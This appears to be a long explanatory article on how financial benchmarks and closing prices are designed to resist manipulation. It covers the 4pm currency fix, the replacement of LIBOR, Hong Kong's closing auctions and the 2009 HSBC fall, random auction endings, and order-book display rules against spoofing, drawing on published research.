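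Hernando-Veciana's model draws on blockchains, where programs use benchmark prices to execute loans and other contracts automatically. A manipulator there pays a fee for each transaction, but with short-term loans, a large price move can cost almost no more than a small one. On the trading platform Mango Markets, a trader spent $10 million inflating the price of a token that served as collateral, borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million against it, and defaulted.

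The model ranks benchmarks only by how much they cost to manipulate. It leaves out random errors, which Duffie and Dworczak's administrator must also consider and which make the median less attractive in practice.

### Measuring how exposed a benchmark is

Even a good formula may fail if the contracts that depend on it are much larger than the market behind it. Zhang offers a way to judge when they are too large, based on each trader's capacity share. If a one-dollar fall in price makes the whole market want to buy 100 more units, and one trader accounts for 10 of them, that trader's capacity share is a tenth. In Zhang's model, a trader with that share who holds 1,000 contracts will buy about 100 extra units to push up the benchmark. When many traders compete, each has a small share and little reason to manipulate, because buying unwanted units barely moves the price.

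Zhang combines the largest trader's capacity share with the volumes of contracts and of underlying trades into a manipulation index. Under some assumptions, the square of the index is a rough upper limit on the share of the benchmark's variance that comes from manipulation, so an index of 0.3 implies a limit of about 9%. Across US futures markets, Zhang estimates that the largest trader's capacity share ranges from about a tenth to a third. In the more competitive markets, contract volume could be about ten times the underlying volume before manipulation distorted prices substantially. In the less competitive ones, manipulation could be a concern even if the two volumes were similar.

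London dealers set a gold benchmark by auction twice a day. Zhang estimates that even if they held contracts worth five to ten times the gold in the auction, manipulation would add variance equal to only 4% to 15% of the normal variation from one auction to the next. The VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, is far more exposed because its formula relies partly on rarely traded options. Zhang's model predicts that manipulation adds about 22 times as much variance to the VIX as true changes in volatility do. It also predicts that an alternative formula would cut the variance from manipulation by a factor of 140 but keep only 69% of the index's sensitivity to true changes, which suggests how much accuracy an administrator might have to give up to resist manipulation.

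### How dealers exploited the 4pm currency fix

The best-documented change to a benchmark formula concerns the WM/Reuters 4pm fix, the main benchmark for exchange rates. *Fixing the Fix?* (Evans, O'Neill and colleagues, 2018), a study published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that funds worth $6 trillion track share indices that use the fix to convert currencies. If a fund trades at any other rate, its returns may differ from those of its index. Many investors therefore ask a bank to buy or sell currency for them at the fix, whatever it turns out to be.

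This gives the bank a stake in the result. Suppose clients have ordered £500 million at the fix. The bank buys the pounds shortly before and during the fixing window, at an average of $1.5004, and its own purchases help lift the fix to $1.5010. The clients pay the higher rate, and the bank makes $300,000. The bank's main risk is that other banks are selling at the same time. A dealer who knows the other banks' client orders can work out which way the price is likely to move, and trade ahead of it with more confidence.

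On 12 June 2013, Bloomberg reported that dealers at major banks had been sharing this information. In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks a total of £1.1 billion. Michelberger and Witte (2015), in *Foreign Exchange Market Microstructure and the WM/Reuters 4pm Fix*, found larger price movements and more volatility around 4pm than at other times of day, and questioned whether clients as a group benefited from using the fix in its existing form.

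The formula already had several defences. For heavily traded currencies it works as follows:

1. In each second of the window, the administrator samples one trade from each trading platform it uses, by a confidential method. It records the trade's price and the best price on the other side of the market.
2. It puts the buyers' prices (bids) in one group and the sellers' prices (offers) in another.
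3. It takes the median of each group.
4. The fix is the midpoint between the two medians.

Because only one trade per second is sampled, a manipulator cannot be sure a particular trade will count, and taking the median means that a few extreme prices hardly move the benchmark. On 15 February 2015, the administrator lengthened the window from one minute to five, so that it now runs from 3:57:30 to 4:02:30. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, had recommended the change. The number of sampled prices grew less than fivefold, because many seconds contain no trade. In pound-dollar trading, 44% of seconds had a trade in the one-minute window and 27% in the five-minute one, so the number of seconds with a trade roughly tripled.

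### What the longer window changed

Evans and colleagues had order and trade data from a major currency platform between 2012 and 2017 that identified each of 838 participants. To test how well the fix resisted manipulation, they simulated random price paths and added large random errors to five of the prices. These outliers had half as much effect on the fix with a five-minute window as with a one-minute window. But the effect was less than one basis point with either window, because taking the median already removed most of the outliers' influence.

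In the simulation, a manipulative trade affects only its own price, so the results may overstate the benefit of a longer window. Suppose a dealer's purchases at the start of the window raise the price by 2 pips (a pip is 0.0001 in most exchange rates). If the effect lasts 30 seconds, the average price rises by 1 pip over a one-minute window and 0.2 pips over a five-minute one. If it lasts at least five minutes, the average rises by 2 pips over either window. The weight in the profit condition set out earlier must therefore include every price the purchases affect, including prices at which other people trade. Evans and colleagues found that dealers' trades during the fix still had an effect of about one basis point five seconds later. They expect a longer window to help when impact fades, but could not say by how much.

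The most encouraging sign in the market itself was that price reversals largely disappeared. Between 2012 and 2014, price moves into the fix tended to reverse during the following 15 minutes, as one would expect if temporary buying or selling pressure had distorted the fix. From 2015 this pattern was generally no longer statistically significant. However, the FCA had fined the banks three months before the window changed, and brought the fix under formal regulation six weeks after. According to *To fix or not to fix, the Fix* (Benenchia, Galati and Lepone, 2025), the reform also created a dedicated surveillance team. Evans and colleagues make no claim about which of these measures removed the reversals.

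Some improvements came before the new rule. In the three months after the Bloomberg story, quoted spreads during the fix fell by about 10% relative to midday for the pound and the Australian dollar against the US dollar. The banks that regulators later fined initiated 19% less trading around the fix. Other large dealers cut by a third the share of their trading that took place just before the window. The formula had not yet changed, so publicity and the threat of punishment probably account for much of this.

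The drawback of the longer window, tracking error, is easier to identify. Tracking error is the gap between a benchmark and the price a user gets when trying to trade at it. Evans and colleagues compared the fix with the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the window. The table shows the typical gap (root mean square) in basis points over the three months before and after the change.

| Currency pair | One-minute window | Five-minute window |
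|---|---|---|
| Pound / US dollar | 0.81 | 6.71 |
| Australian dollar / US dollar | 1.06 | 11.57 |
| Euro / US dollar | 1.38 | 3.22 |
| Euro / Hungarian forint | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Euro / Swedish krona | 2.47 | 1.65 |

According to the summary, tracking error rose by a factor of two to five in the largest currencies, but the figures for the pound and the Australian dollar show increases of eight and eleven times. On a £10 million trade, a gap of 6.71 basis points is about £6,700. The gap can help or hurt the user, so it is mainly a risk, but a fund that must match an index wants to avoid it in either direction.

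Part of the increase follows from the formula. The distance a randomly moving price strays grows with the square root of time, so a window five times as long means about 2.2 times the error, which Evans and colleagues also found in simulations. Users can reduce the error by splitting an order across the window. Two trades instead of one cut it by 36%, and five instead of two cut it by a further 37%. But the platform's minimum trade is one million units of currency, so smaller users can't split their orders much.

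Changes in trading probably added to the cost. After the window changed, quoted spreads rose by 6% to 7% for the pound and the Australian dollar, and the volume of orders waiting at the best price fell by more than a fifth. Traders did not pay wider spreads on average in these two currencies, perhaps because they timed their trades better. Dealers now used programs to spread client orders evenly across the five minutes. Evans and colleagues found some evidence that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, could detect these orders and profit from them. Some users also turned to a service that matches buyers and sellers before the window opens, so their trades take place at the benchmark price but are not used to calculate it.

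A different average might have worked better than the median. When Evans and colleagues compared formulas on simulated prices that included outliers, the median was much further from the true average price than a mean that trimmed or capped the most extreme 5% of prices at each end, especially over a five-minute window. They conclude that trimmed and capped means are almost as robust as the median and much more precise, which fits Hernando-Veciana's case for trimmed means when both robustness and precision matter.

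### Whether an even longer window would help

Some in the industry have called for a 20-minute window. Benenchia and colleagues tested this by recalculating the fix with windows of 5, 10 and 20 minutes and comparing the results, using data on six currency pairs from February 2015 to the end of 2023. They published their research plan in advance. Their data came from Refinitiv, which administers the benchmark. One of them works there and another used to.

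They conclude that the minimal gains in robustness from longer windows would not justify the cost of changing trading and surveillance systems. Averaged over all trading days, the windows differed by about a tenth of a pip or less, and the direction of the difference varied by currency. Price reversals remained rare after 2015, with exceptions mainly in 2020 and 2021.

Their figures also show a drawback of a longer window for users. The gap between the fix and the average price in the window varied 60% to 95% more with a 20-minute window than with a 5-minute one, depending on the currency. This is close to the doubling that the square-root rule predicts for a window four times as long. With the 5-minute window, the gaps were typically less than one pip, much smaller than those in the table above. The two studies calculated the gaps differently, but the contrast suggests that the first three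 months after the reform may have been unusually bad.

The study has two important limits. It measures robustness by how much the administrator's outlier checks change the fix, which reveals little about a manipulator who trades at plausible prices. And all the trades were made under the five-minute rule, so the comparison cannot show how traders would respond to a different one. The study also finds that the fix may work less well on the last trading day of the month, when many funds adjust their currency holdings at once. A longer window did not reliably help then either.

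### Replacing panels with market prices

A simpler case is ISDAFIX, a benchmark for the fixed rate in interest-rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other a floating one. Until 2015 it relied on submissions from a panel of banks. The administrator then began to calculate it from quotes on trading platforms. A dealer who posts a false quote there may have to trade at that price, a risk that a false submission did not carry. Aquilina and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Evans and colleagues, found that the swap market became more liquid after the change and attributed this to more transparent market prices. This is evidence that the change benefited honest users, though it does not measure manipulation.

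LIBOR could not make the same move as easily, because banks made too few loans to each other to supply a reliable daily price. Official working groups, whose reports Duffie and Stein helped to write, recommended adding other kinds of bank borrowing, such as large certificates of deposit. But the groups doubted that even this could support such a large derivatives market, and urged users to move to rates from deeper markets. Few traders wanted to switch first, because each preferred the benchmark that everyone else was using. Duffie and Stein argued that policymakers might have to guide the move, and regulators eventually ended LIBOR. The dollar LIBOR panel made its last submissions in June 2023.

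The main US successor to LIBOR is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It is the volume-weighted median rate on overnight loans backed by US government debt, so half the money is lent at or below it. These loans total more than a trillion dollars a day, and a manipulator would have to distort a large part of that lending to move the median far. In Britain, SONIA replaced sterling LIBOR. It is a trimmed average of the rates banks pay to borrow overnight without collateral.

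These rates are harder to manipulate partly because they measure something different from LIBOR, which included the extra interest that lenders demand in case a bank fails. A bank that lent at LIBOR therefore earned more when banks' borrowing costs rose. If it lends at SOFR, a banking crisis may push up its borrowing costs while its loan income falls. Banks also used LIBOR contracts to insure against a general rise in their borrowing costs. Insurance against a rise in one bank's own costs is hard to buy, because the bank knows more about its health than the seller does.

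Borrowers lost some certainty too. With three-month LIBOR, they knew at the start of the period how much interest they would owe at the end. With an overnight rate, they usually learn the full amount only when the period is nearly over, unless their contract uses a forward-looking version derived from futures prices. Duffie and Stein expected a nearly risk-free rate to work as well or better for the many traders who used LIBOR only to bet on or hedge the general level of interest rates.

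## Changing how the closing price is set

A share's closing price is a benchmark too. Funds use it to value their holdings, and many derivatives settle on it. An exchange can calculate it from the last trades of the day or set it in a call auction. An auction lets traders deal at the closing price itself, which they can't do when that price is an average of past trades. In 2015, when Hong Kong had no closing auction, HKEX, the company that runs its stock exchange, estimated that index funds were missing the closing price by between a few and just over ten basis points. It put the cost at hundreds of millions of Hong Kong dollars a year, possibly more than a billion.

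Exchanges also expected auctions to be harder to manipulate. Shortly before the close of continuous trading, a modest order can set the last price because it only has to use up the few orders waiting. An auction brings together everyone who still wants to trade that day, so a manipulator has to outweigh all of them. In *How should we ring the closing bell?*, Dyhrberg, Félez-Viñas and colleagues (2022) studied 45 markets that changed their closing rules over 17 years and found that closing auctions generally lowered trading costs and the estimated probability of manipulation. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the detailed rules, and Hong Kong's first closing auction lacked the most important ones.

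### How an auction finds its price

Traders can send two kinds of order to a closing auction. A limit order names the worst price the trader will accept, and a market order accepts any price. When the auction ends, the exchange chooses the price at which the most shares can change hands.

*Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions* (Suen and Wan, 2012) illustrates Hong Kong's method with an example. Buyers have entered market orders for 1,000 shares and limit orders for 1,000 shares at each of $39, $38 and $37. Sellers have entered market orders for 2,000 shares and limit orders for 1,000 at $37, 500 at $38 and 10,000 at $39.

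| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares traded | Left unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $39 | 2,000 | 13,500 | 2,000 | 11,500 |
| $38 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 500 |
| $37 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Either $38 or $37 would let 3,000 shares trade. The exchange breaks the tie by choosing the price that leaves fewer shares unmatched, which is $38.

This tie-break can have odd results when one side is much larger than the other. Suppose that just before the deadline someone enters a market order to sell 18,000 shares. The price falls by a dollar to $37, where the most shares can trade because all 4,000 that buyers want find a seller. If the auction also contains an offer to sell 100 shares at $33, the two prices tie, because buyers want the same 4,000 shares at either price. At $33, however, the seller who insists on $37 drops out, which leaves 16,100 shares unmatched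 instead of 17,100. The exchange therefore chooses $33, so the 100-share offer lowers the price by another four dollars.

### Hong Kong's first auction

HKEX introduced its closing auction on 26 May 2008. Until then, it had set the closing price as the median of five prices recorded at 15-second intervals in the last minute of trading. The auction began when continuous trading ended at 4 pm and lasted exactly ten minutes. Traders could see the indicative price throughout, meaning the price that would result if the auction ended at that moment. In the first eight minutes, they could enter, change or cancel market or limit orders. In the last two, they could enter only market orders and could not cancel any orders.

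Price limits were very loose. Traders could place limit orders at any price from one-ninth of the 4 pm price to nine times that price, a range of −89% to +800%. In continuous trading, orders had to stay within 24 price steps of the market, or about 2.4% either way for a share at HK$50.

The fixed deadline added to the danger because a trader could send a very large order in the last seconds, when few others had time to respond. Those who did respond in time could use only a market order, which meant accepting whatever price resulted.

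HKEX had copied the design from its opening auction, which had caused few problems in six years. Suen and Wan argue that this record was misleading, because few people had much to gain from distorting the opening price, while derivatives in Hong Kong depended on closing prices. They also compared the rules at ten other major exchanges, all of which had at least one safeguard that Hong Kong lacked: a daily price limit, a random ending, or a procedure for slowing large price moves in the auction.

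Some shares soon began to swing sharply during the auction, particularly on days when index funds had to adjust their holdings. In February 2009 HKEX decided to limit auction prices to within 2% of the 4 pm price, starting in June, but the biggest incident happened before the limit took effect.

### The fall in HSBC shares

HSBC was the largest company on the exchange. On 9 March 2009 its shares fell from HK$43.5 to HK$37.7 in normal trading, according to HKEX's *Trading in HSBC shares during Today's Closing Auction Session* (2009). During the closing auction the indicative price stayed between HK$37 and HK$38 until the last three seconds. Then a very large sell order arrived and the price dropped to HK$33, which became the closing price. The next morning the shares opened at HK$37.25.

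Suen and Wan put the order at more than 4.7 million shares, half the volume due to trade at that point. They suspected a planned attack, partly because someone had entered and then cancelled an offer at exactly HK$33 in the previous day's auction.

The market regulator investigated and found no manipulation. According to the Securities and Futures Commission's *SFAT allows review for ex-Deutsche trader over trading of HSBC shares* (2013), a derivatives trader at Deutsche Bank had entered sell orders for 5.4 million shares to hedge an options position, and sold 3.8 million of them at HK$33. The low limit order came from a retail investor, unconnected to the trader, who had bought more HSBC shares that day than he could pay for and kept cutting his price to sell some. Together, the huge market order and the tiny offer far below the market produced the same effect as in Suen and Wan's example.

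The regulator nevertheless decided to reprimand the trader for negligence, and he appealed. The Securities and Futures Appeals Tribunal overturned the decision in its *Reasons for Determination* (2013) and called the auction "an accident waiting to happen". The trader had a legitimate reason to wait, because the number of shares he needed to sell depended on the closing price. He had sent large orders in the last seconds on 29 earlier occasions without trouble. He could see only the five best prices on each side of the market, so he could not have known about the offer at HK$33.

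A tighter price limit would have prevented this fall, but training or punishing manipulators would not have, since neither participant was trying to distort the price. HKEX suspended the auction from 23 March 2009 and went back to the median of five prices, so the 2% limit never took effect.

### Whether other late orders were manipulation

Suen and Wan looked for a wider pattern in 39 large companies over 34 months, covering the year before the auction, the ten months with it and the year after. The return to the old rule makes the study stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a steady trend could not explain an effect that began and ended with the auction.

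For each stock on each day, they compared the five seconds before the exchange set the price with four other five-second intervals in the same closing minute. They recorded a late surge if the change was largest in those five seconds. The table shows the share of days with a surge, averaged over all the stocks.

| Late surge in | Year before | With the auction | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 12.5% | 22.2% | 15.0% |
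| Price | 17.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Both at once | 3.3% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

Simultaneous surges in price and volume became about twice as common, but price surges overall became rarer, which suggests that the auction usually absorbed late orders well. A late rush of orders also doesn't prove manipulation, since any trader who needs to hedge at the closing price has the same reason to wait as the trader at Deutsche Bank.

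Better evidence of a motive comes from callable bull/bear contracts, a popular kind of derivative in Hong Kong. A bull contract gains value when a stock rises, and ends early if the stock falls to a set level. The issuer then pays the holder the lowest price the stock reaches afterwards, usually including the close, minus a fixed strike price. Suppose the strike price is $80 and the contract ends when the stock touches $90. If the lowest price after that is $82, the issuer owes $2, but if it can push the close down to $81, it owes only $1. A bear contract works the other way round, so its issuer gains from a high close. Three issuers accounted for about three-quarters of these contracts by value, so a single firm could have a lot to gain.

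During the auction period, a late price surge was 3.1 percentage points more likely for each contract on the stock that ended that day. The price also tended to move in the issuer's favour. It was 6 percentage points more likely to fall in the last five seconds when a bull contract ended, and 4 points more likely to rise when a bear contract did. Without the auction, these links almost disappeared. However, some of the late selling may have been hedging rather than manipulation, because issuers often hold shares to hedge a bull contract and have to sell them when it ends.

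Suen and Wan also checked whether prices bounced back, as they should after a temporary distortion. For each period, they took the ten largest price moves in the last ten minutes of the day. With the auction, about 87% of the move had reversed by the next morning, compared with 12% in the year after. Ten cases is a small sample, and the fall in HSBC was large enough to be one of them. A reversal shows that the closing price was wrong, but not that anyone intended it. Across all days the difference was smaller. With the auction, 24% of the late move reversed, compared with 17% in the year before and 12% in the year after.

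The loose price limits seem to have mattered. When the indicative price in the last two minutes went beyond the 24 steps that continuous trading allowed, the share price moved back by about 2 percentage points overnight. After moves of a similar size in the periods without the auction, it moved back by only 0.3 points.

On an average day, though, the auction seems to have produced better prices. Suen and Wan measured how much of the variation in each stock's daily return the overall market explained, reasoning that a good closing price reflects all the news affecting the market. The market explained about 64% of the variation with the auction, 57% before it and 49% after. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because stocks tend to move together in a crisis and the auction ran through the crash of late 2008. The exchange therefore had to choose between the auction, which was usually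 better but sometimes failed badly, and a safer but less accurate rule. It eventually chose the auction and set out to limit the failures.

### The safeguards of 2016

HKEX relaunched the auction on 25 July 2016 for larger companies and later extended it to all shares. HKEX's *Trading Mechanism of CAS in the Securities Market* (2024) sets out the timetable.

| Time | What traders can do | Prices allowed for new limit orders |
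|---|---|---|
| 4:00 to 4:01 pm | Nothing, while the exchange calculates a reference price | None |
| 4:01 to 4:06 pm | Enter, change and cancel orders | Within 5% of the reference price |
| 4:06 to 4:08 pm | Enter orders only | Between the highest bid and the lowest offer at 4:06 |
| 4:08 to 4:10 pm | Enter orders only, until the auction ends at a random moment | The same |

The reference price is the median of five prices from the last minute of continuous trading, which is how the closing price was previously set. The price limits prevent orders like the one at HK$33. With a reference price of about HK$37.7, the auction would have rejected any offer below about HK$35.8, so HSBC could not have closed lower.

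A limit can also restrict a genuine price change. After the auction, the Deutsche Bank trader sold most of his remaining HSBC shares in London at HK$35.39, below the lowest price the new limit would have allowed in Hong Kong. His selling may have lowered the London price, but HSBC was already trading there about 6% below the Hong Kong price before he sent his orders.

The ban on cancelling stops spoofers from withdrawing their orders just before the end. The first auction had this rule too, but it also banned new limit orders in the last two minutes. Traders can now enter limit orders until the end, so if someone pushes the price down, others can offer to buy while setting a maximum price they will pay.

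The random ending removes the advantage of waiting. If the auction is equally likely to end at any moment in the last two minutes, an order sent five seconds before 4:10 has only a 4% chance of arriving in time. An order sent ten seconds after 4:08 has a 92% chance, but other traders then have almost a minute, on average, to respond. The random ending also puts hedgers at some disadvantage, because they too must commit before they know the closing price.

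Under the profit condition set out earlier, the price limit caps how far a manipulator can move the benchmark but leaves small distortions as profitable as before. IFEC's *Closing auction session*, a guide from Hong Kong's investor-education body, warns that the close can still differ from the reference price by up to 5% and affect related derivatives. A 5% move is worth a lot of money to someone with a large enough outside stake.

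Later research suggests that the new design works better. Park, Suen and Wan (2022), in *Call auction design and closing price manipulation*, confirmed that the first auction was vulnerable, finding that prices reversed more overnight after derivatives expired or large orders arrived just before the close. An earlier version of that work found that the redesign significantly reduced manipulation of the close, according to a summary by Han, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *Reexamining the Impact of Closing Call Auction on Market Quality*.

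*Callable bull/bear contracts, call auction sessions, and price manipulations* (Lei, Ma and Yick, 2020) examines how often a price move during an auction ended one of these contracts early. Early endings were significantly less likely under the new design than under the old one, and the unusual price moves around them were smaller. The paper concludes that the safeguards reduced manipulation.

The financial crisis also complicates any comparison of 2008–09 with the years after 2016, because large price moves during the crisis would have ended more contracts whatever the rules were. Lei and colleagues found a similar decline in the morning auction, although HKEX did not reform that auction until 2020. They suggest that distorted closing prices had been causing large corrections the next morning, and that better closing rules therefore led to calmer openings. A generally calmer market would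 have had the same effect, so the morning decline is consistent with either explanation.

### Random endings in Korea and elsewhere

Korea's exchange tried a milder version of the random ending, which applied only when an auction met certain conditions. Eom, Kwon and Park (2021), in *Effectiveness of the conditional random‐end trading mechanism on the Korea Exchange*, found with some reservations that it made prices more stable, and found it somewhat effective at filtering out spoofing. It also made opening prices more accurate but caused closing prices to overshoot.

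The rule failed in its most serious test, a manipulation of Korean shares and derivatives in 2010 known as the Option Shock. The exchange then made the random ending unconditional. A conditional rule has an obvious weakness, because the deadline stays fixed whenever the conditions are not met. A trader who can avoid triggering them still knows exactly when the auction will end. (Korea also changed how much of the order book traders could see, a separate reform.)

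Even an unconditional random ending helps only if other traders are willing and able to trade against the manipulator. Extra time makes little difference if the manipulator's order is too large for them to absorb, or if they think it reflects real news.

Evidence from other markets is mostly favourable. *Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?* (2023) examines three stock markets that introduced random endings for their opening and closing auctions. Sudden price jumps at the end of the auction became less likely, and prices became less volatile.

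Dyhrberg and colleagues also found that random endings helped, but price limits and automatic extensions helped more. Unlike a random ending, an extension delays the close only if the price is about to land outside a set range. The delay gives other traders a chance to respond.

One safeguard, letting traders change and cancel orders during the auction, tended to help in developed markets and do harm in emerging ones. Exchanges often choose their rules in response to problems they already have, so cause and effect are hard to separate even with the statistical corrections that Dyhrberg and colleagues applied. The researchers also could not observe manipulation directly, so they inferred it from signs such as overnight price reversals, partly with an index based on prosecuted cases.

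### Trading that moved to before the auction

Until 20 August 2018, the Shanghai exchange set the closing price as the volume-weighted average price over the last minute of trading. It then replaced the last three minutes of trading with a call auction, and activity moved to the minutes before the auction. Shenzhen, mainland China's other main exchange, had used a closing auction since 2006, so Han and colleagues could compare 738 Shanghai stocks with 172 Shenzhen stocks over the three months before and after the change.

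After the reform, a smaller share of the day's trading took place in Shanghai's last three minutes, and a larger share took place in the three minutes before them. Prices became more volatile in the last 15 minutes before the auction, but the closing price was closer to the average price over those 15 minutes. Prices did not reflect information significantly better than before.

Han and colleagues suggest that the shift happened because manipulating the close had become more expensive and because traders wanted to avoid being left with unfilled orders overnight. They judge that the reform broadly achieved its aims. But volume and volatility do not measure how much of the shifted trading was manipulation, so a smoother closing price is only weak evidence that manipulation fell.

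Data from Athens come closer to answering this question because they identify the investor behind each trade. *Market abuse under different close price determination mechanisms* (Alexakis, Pappas and Skarmeas, 2021) examines heavily traded stocks around two rule changes. In November 2005 the Athens exchange replaced a volume-weighted average with a closing auction. In January 2017 it changed the auction's safeguards, dropping a rule that limited how far the price could move. The paper covers the three months before and after each change and focuses on investors who accounted for a large part of the trading.

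After the auction replaced the average, these investors had significantly less influence on the closing price, but still some. Attempts to push the price down became more common. Some of the activity also moved to the reference price, which the exchange sets just before the auction begins. Moving manipulation to another time, product or venue after a rule change is called displacement. The different safeguards in 2017 did not stop it. Alexakis and colleagues conclude that a study of the auction alone could wrongly report that manipulation had disappeared.

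The findings depend on how they identified manipulators. They looked for large investors whose trading over several months fitted an attempt to influence the price, but some of those may have been honest traders with a lot to buy or sell. Even so, the shift matches Suen and Wan's prediction about Hong Kong's planned 2% limit. They expected manipulators to switch to influencing the 4 pm price, because it would determine which closing prices were possible.

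A tight limit makes this problem worse. Suppose a share is worth HK$100, and someone pushes the reference price down to HK$94 just before the auction. With a 2% limit, the share cannot close above HK$95.88, even if many buyers know that this is too low. With a 5% limit, it can recover to HK$98.70. The wider limit leaves more room to distort the price during the auction, but also more room to correct an earlier distortion. Hong Kong protects the reference price by taking the median of five prices over a minute, so a manipulator has to move at least three of them.

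## Changing what traders can see of each other's orders

An exchange can ban cancellations in the last minutes of an auction, but not all day. *Algos gone wild* (Khomyn and Putniņš, 2021) reports that traders cancel 97% of orders in US stock markets before they are filled, and finds that high cancellation rates often have legitimate causes, such as volatile prices or trading spread over several venues. A firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share has to withdraw its offers whenever news changes what the share is worth. Exchanges have therefore tried to weaken spoofing during continuous trading by changing which orders they display or what it costs to place and cancel them.

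### Why a false order moves the price

Spoofing works only if other traders treat the order book as evidence, and they have good reason to. When buyers are waiting for more shares than sellers are offering, the price is more likely to rise next. Seeing the book also helps someone with a large order estimate its cost.

Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) use a small example in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* to show how a spoofer exploits this. A trader wants two shares. One is on offer at $10 and another at $11, so buying both now costs $21. All prices are about to move up or down by $1. If they rise, the two shares will cost $23, and if they fall, $19. When both moves are equally likely, a trader who waits will still pay $21 on average, so waiting gains nothing.

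Now suppose the trader posts a false offer to sell one share, slightly above the lowest real offer. Other traders see more supply, and the chance of a rise drops to 40%. Waiting then costs $20.60 on average, a saving of 40 cents. But if somebody accepts the false offer, the trader must buy back the share for $1 more than they received, so the trick is profitable only if the chance of acceptance is below 40%.

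If the other traders ignored the false offer, the chance of a rise would stay at 50%, and the spoofer would take the risk without gaining anything. A designer can therefore reduce the effect of false orders by changing the display, or force spoofers to place them where someone is more likely to accept them. A charge for placing or cancelling the order would also reduce the 40 cents.

Spoofing does not work on traders who ignore the order book. It harmed the traders who used the book to predict prices in the simulations in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), which concerns algorithms that might learn to spoof.

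False orders are hard to tell from honest ones by their effects. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a model on bitcoin and ether trading on the exchange Coinbase to predict how each new order would shift the price. They found that 31% of large orders could have been used for spoofing. Many of the traders who placed them may not have intended to spoof, but their orders could have moved the price in the same way. Under a display rule, nobody needs to work out what a trader intended.

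### Korea stops publishing the totals

Until the end of 2001, the Korea Exchange displayed the number of shares waiting at the five best prices on each side of the market. It also published separate totals for all waiting buy orders and all waiting sell orders, including those too far from the market price to be among the five best prices.

A sample order book in KRX's *Publication of Quotation Information*, the exchange's description of its display, shows why the totals were a problem. The ten best bids range from 10,550 won down to 10,100 won and total 20,000 shares, while the ten best offers total 12,040. Suppose these are the only orders, and someone adds an order to buy 20,000 shares at 9,000 won. The price would have to fall by about 15% before that order could trade. Yet under the old rule, the published buy total would have doubled to 40,000 shares, more than three times the sell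 total, even though the new order would not have appeared in the list of prices.

On 2 January 2002 the exchange dropped the totals and began to show ten prices on each side instead of five. Traders would no longer see the order at 9,000 won. KRX still publishes a total, but only for the ten prices it shows. To inflate that total in this example, a spoofer must bid at least 10,100 won, which is within about 4% of the best bid, so a modest fall in the price could fill the order. In September 2002 the exchange also removed the totals from its call auctions, a separate measure from the random endings it used there.

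The main study of the reform is *Microstructure-based manipulation* by Lee, Eom and Park (2013). Their data included every order and trade on the exchange, with the account behind each one. They define spoofing orders as orders that have little chance of trading but mislead others into seeing an imbalance in the book. According to Fabre and Challet, Lee, Eom and Park identified these orders by setting thresholds for an order's features and for the trader's sequence of actions. This method requires account data because a false order looks suspicious mainly in combination with the same trader's other orders.

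Lee and colleagues found that spoofers earned substantial extra profits and placed about half of their false orders alongside day trading. They preferred volatile, low-priced shares in small companies with less transparent management. After the exchange changed its display, spoofing orders became far less frequent.

In an earlier study with two of the same authors, *Manipulative Orders in Korea Stock Exchange*, Park, Lee and Jang (2004) classed about 1% of all orders as manipulative, most of them orders to buy. Stocks with more manipulative orders had more volatile prices, and a smaller proportion of orders in those stocks led to trades. Manipulators earned an extra 2.5% on their investment compared with normal trading. After the reform, manipulative orders made up a smaller proportion of all orders and had less effect on the market.

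But Park, Lee and Jang still found extra profits after the reform, and concluded that traders still had an incentive to spoof. The new display made spoofing rarer but not unprofitable. The traders who continued may have been unusually skilled or chosen shares where spoofing still worked, so their profits do not show what the traders who stopped could have earned.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. The exchange changed the rule for the whole market at once, leaving no unaffected shares for comparison. Spoofers might also have moved their false orders closer to the market price, where orders are more likely to trade. A definition that looks for orders with little chance of trading could miss these, and the shift would then look like a decline in spoofing.

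The reform seems to have done little harm to honest traders. They could no longer see a number that was easy to fake, but they could now see orders at five more prices on each side.

### Hiding the best prices

Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018), in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, propose hiding the orders nearest the market price, whereas Korea hid those furthest from it. Their exchange conceals a fixed number of the best price levels on each side of the order book and displays the rest. Traders can still trade at the hidden prices but cannot see them in advance.

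A spoofer wants a false buy order to be seen but not executed, so they place it just below the highest visible bid. If the exchange hides the two highest bid levels, there will be real bids at three or more prices above the false order. The false order is then further from the prices at which people trade and should affect their expectations less.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues simulated a market in which 64 ordinary traders and one exploiter trade a single asset worth about 100,000. Each ordinary trader has a rough estimate of the asset's value and personal reasons for wanting more or less of it. They choose among 13 strategies of two types:

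- Nine "zero intelligence" strategies set a price from the trader's own estimate and a random profit margin. A false order does not affect this calculation.
- Four "heuristic belief learning" strategies use the record of which recent orders traded and which did not. From this they estimate the chance of success at each price, then choose the price with the highest expected gain.

A spoofer can fool only the belief learners. In their earlier work, Wang and Wellman found that belief learning makes prices more accurate and increases traders' combined gains. It remained popular when a spoofer was present because it was still worth using despite the losses from spoofing. A market therefore can't rely on the victims to make spoofing pointless by ignoring the order book.

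The exploiter buys cheaply during the first 1,000 of 10,000 time steps. It then posts false buy orders for 200 units and moves them whenever the highest visible bid changes. Ordinary traders order one unit at a time. From step 2,000 the exploiter sells what it bought, and the false orders are meant to raise the price it gets.

A new display changes how ordinary traders behave as well as what a spoofer can do. The researchers therefore searched for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another of the strategies considered. They did this for each of three kinds of market with zero, one, two and four hidden levels, and simulated each combination they tested at least 20,000 times. To limit the number of combinations, they approximated the 64-trader market with a four-player game.

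Without spoofing, belief learning generally remained popular when one or two levels were hidden. Hiding four could lead many traders to abandon it, and traders' combined gains fell. When the exploiter was free to spoof, hiding levels made spoofing less likely in most settings and eliminated it in some.

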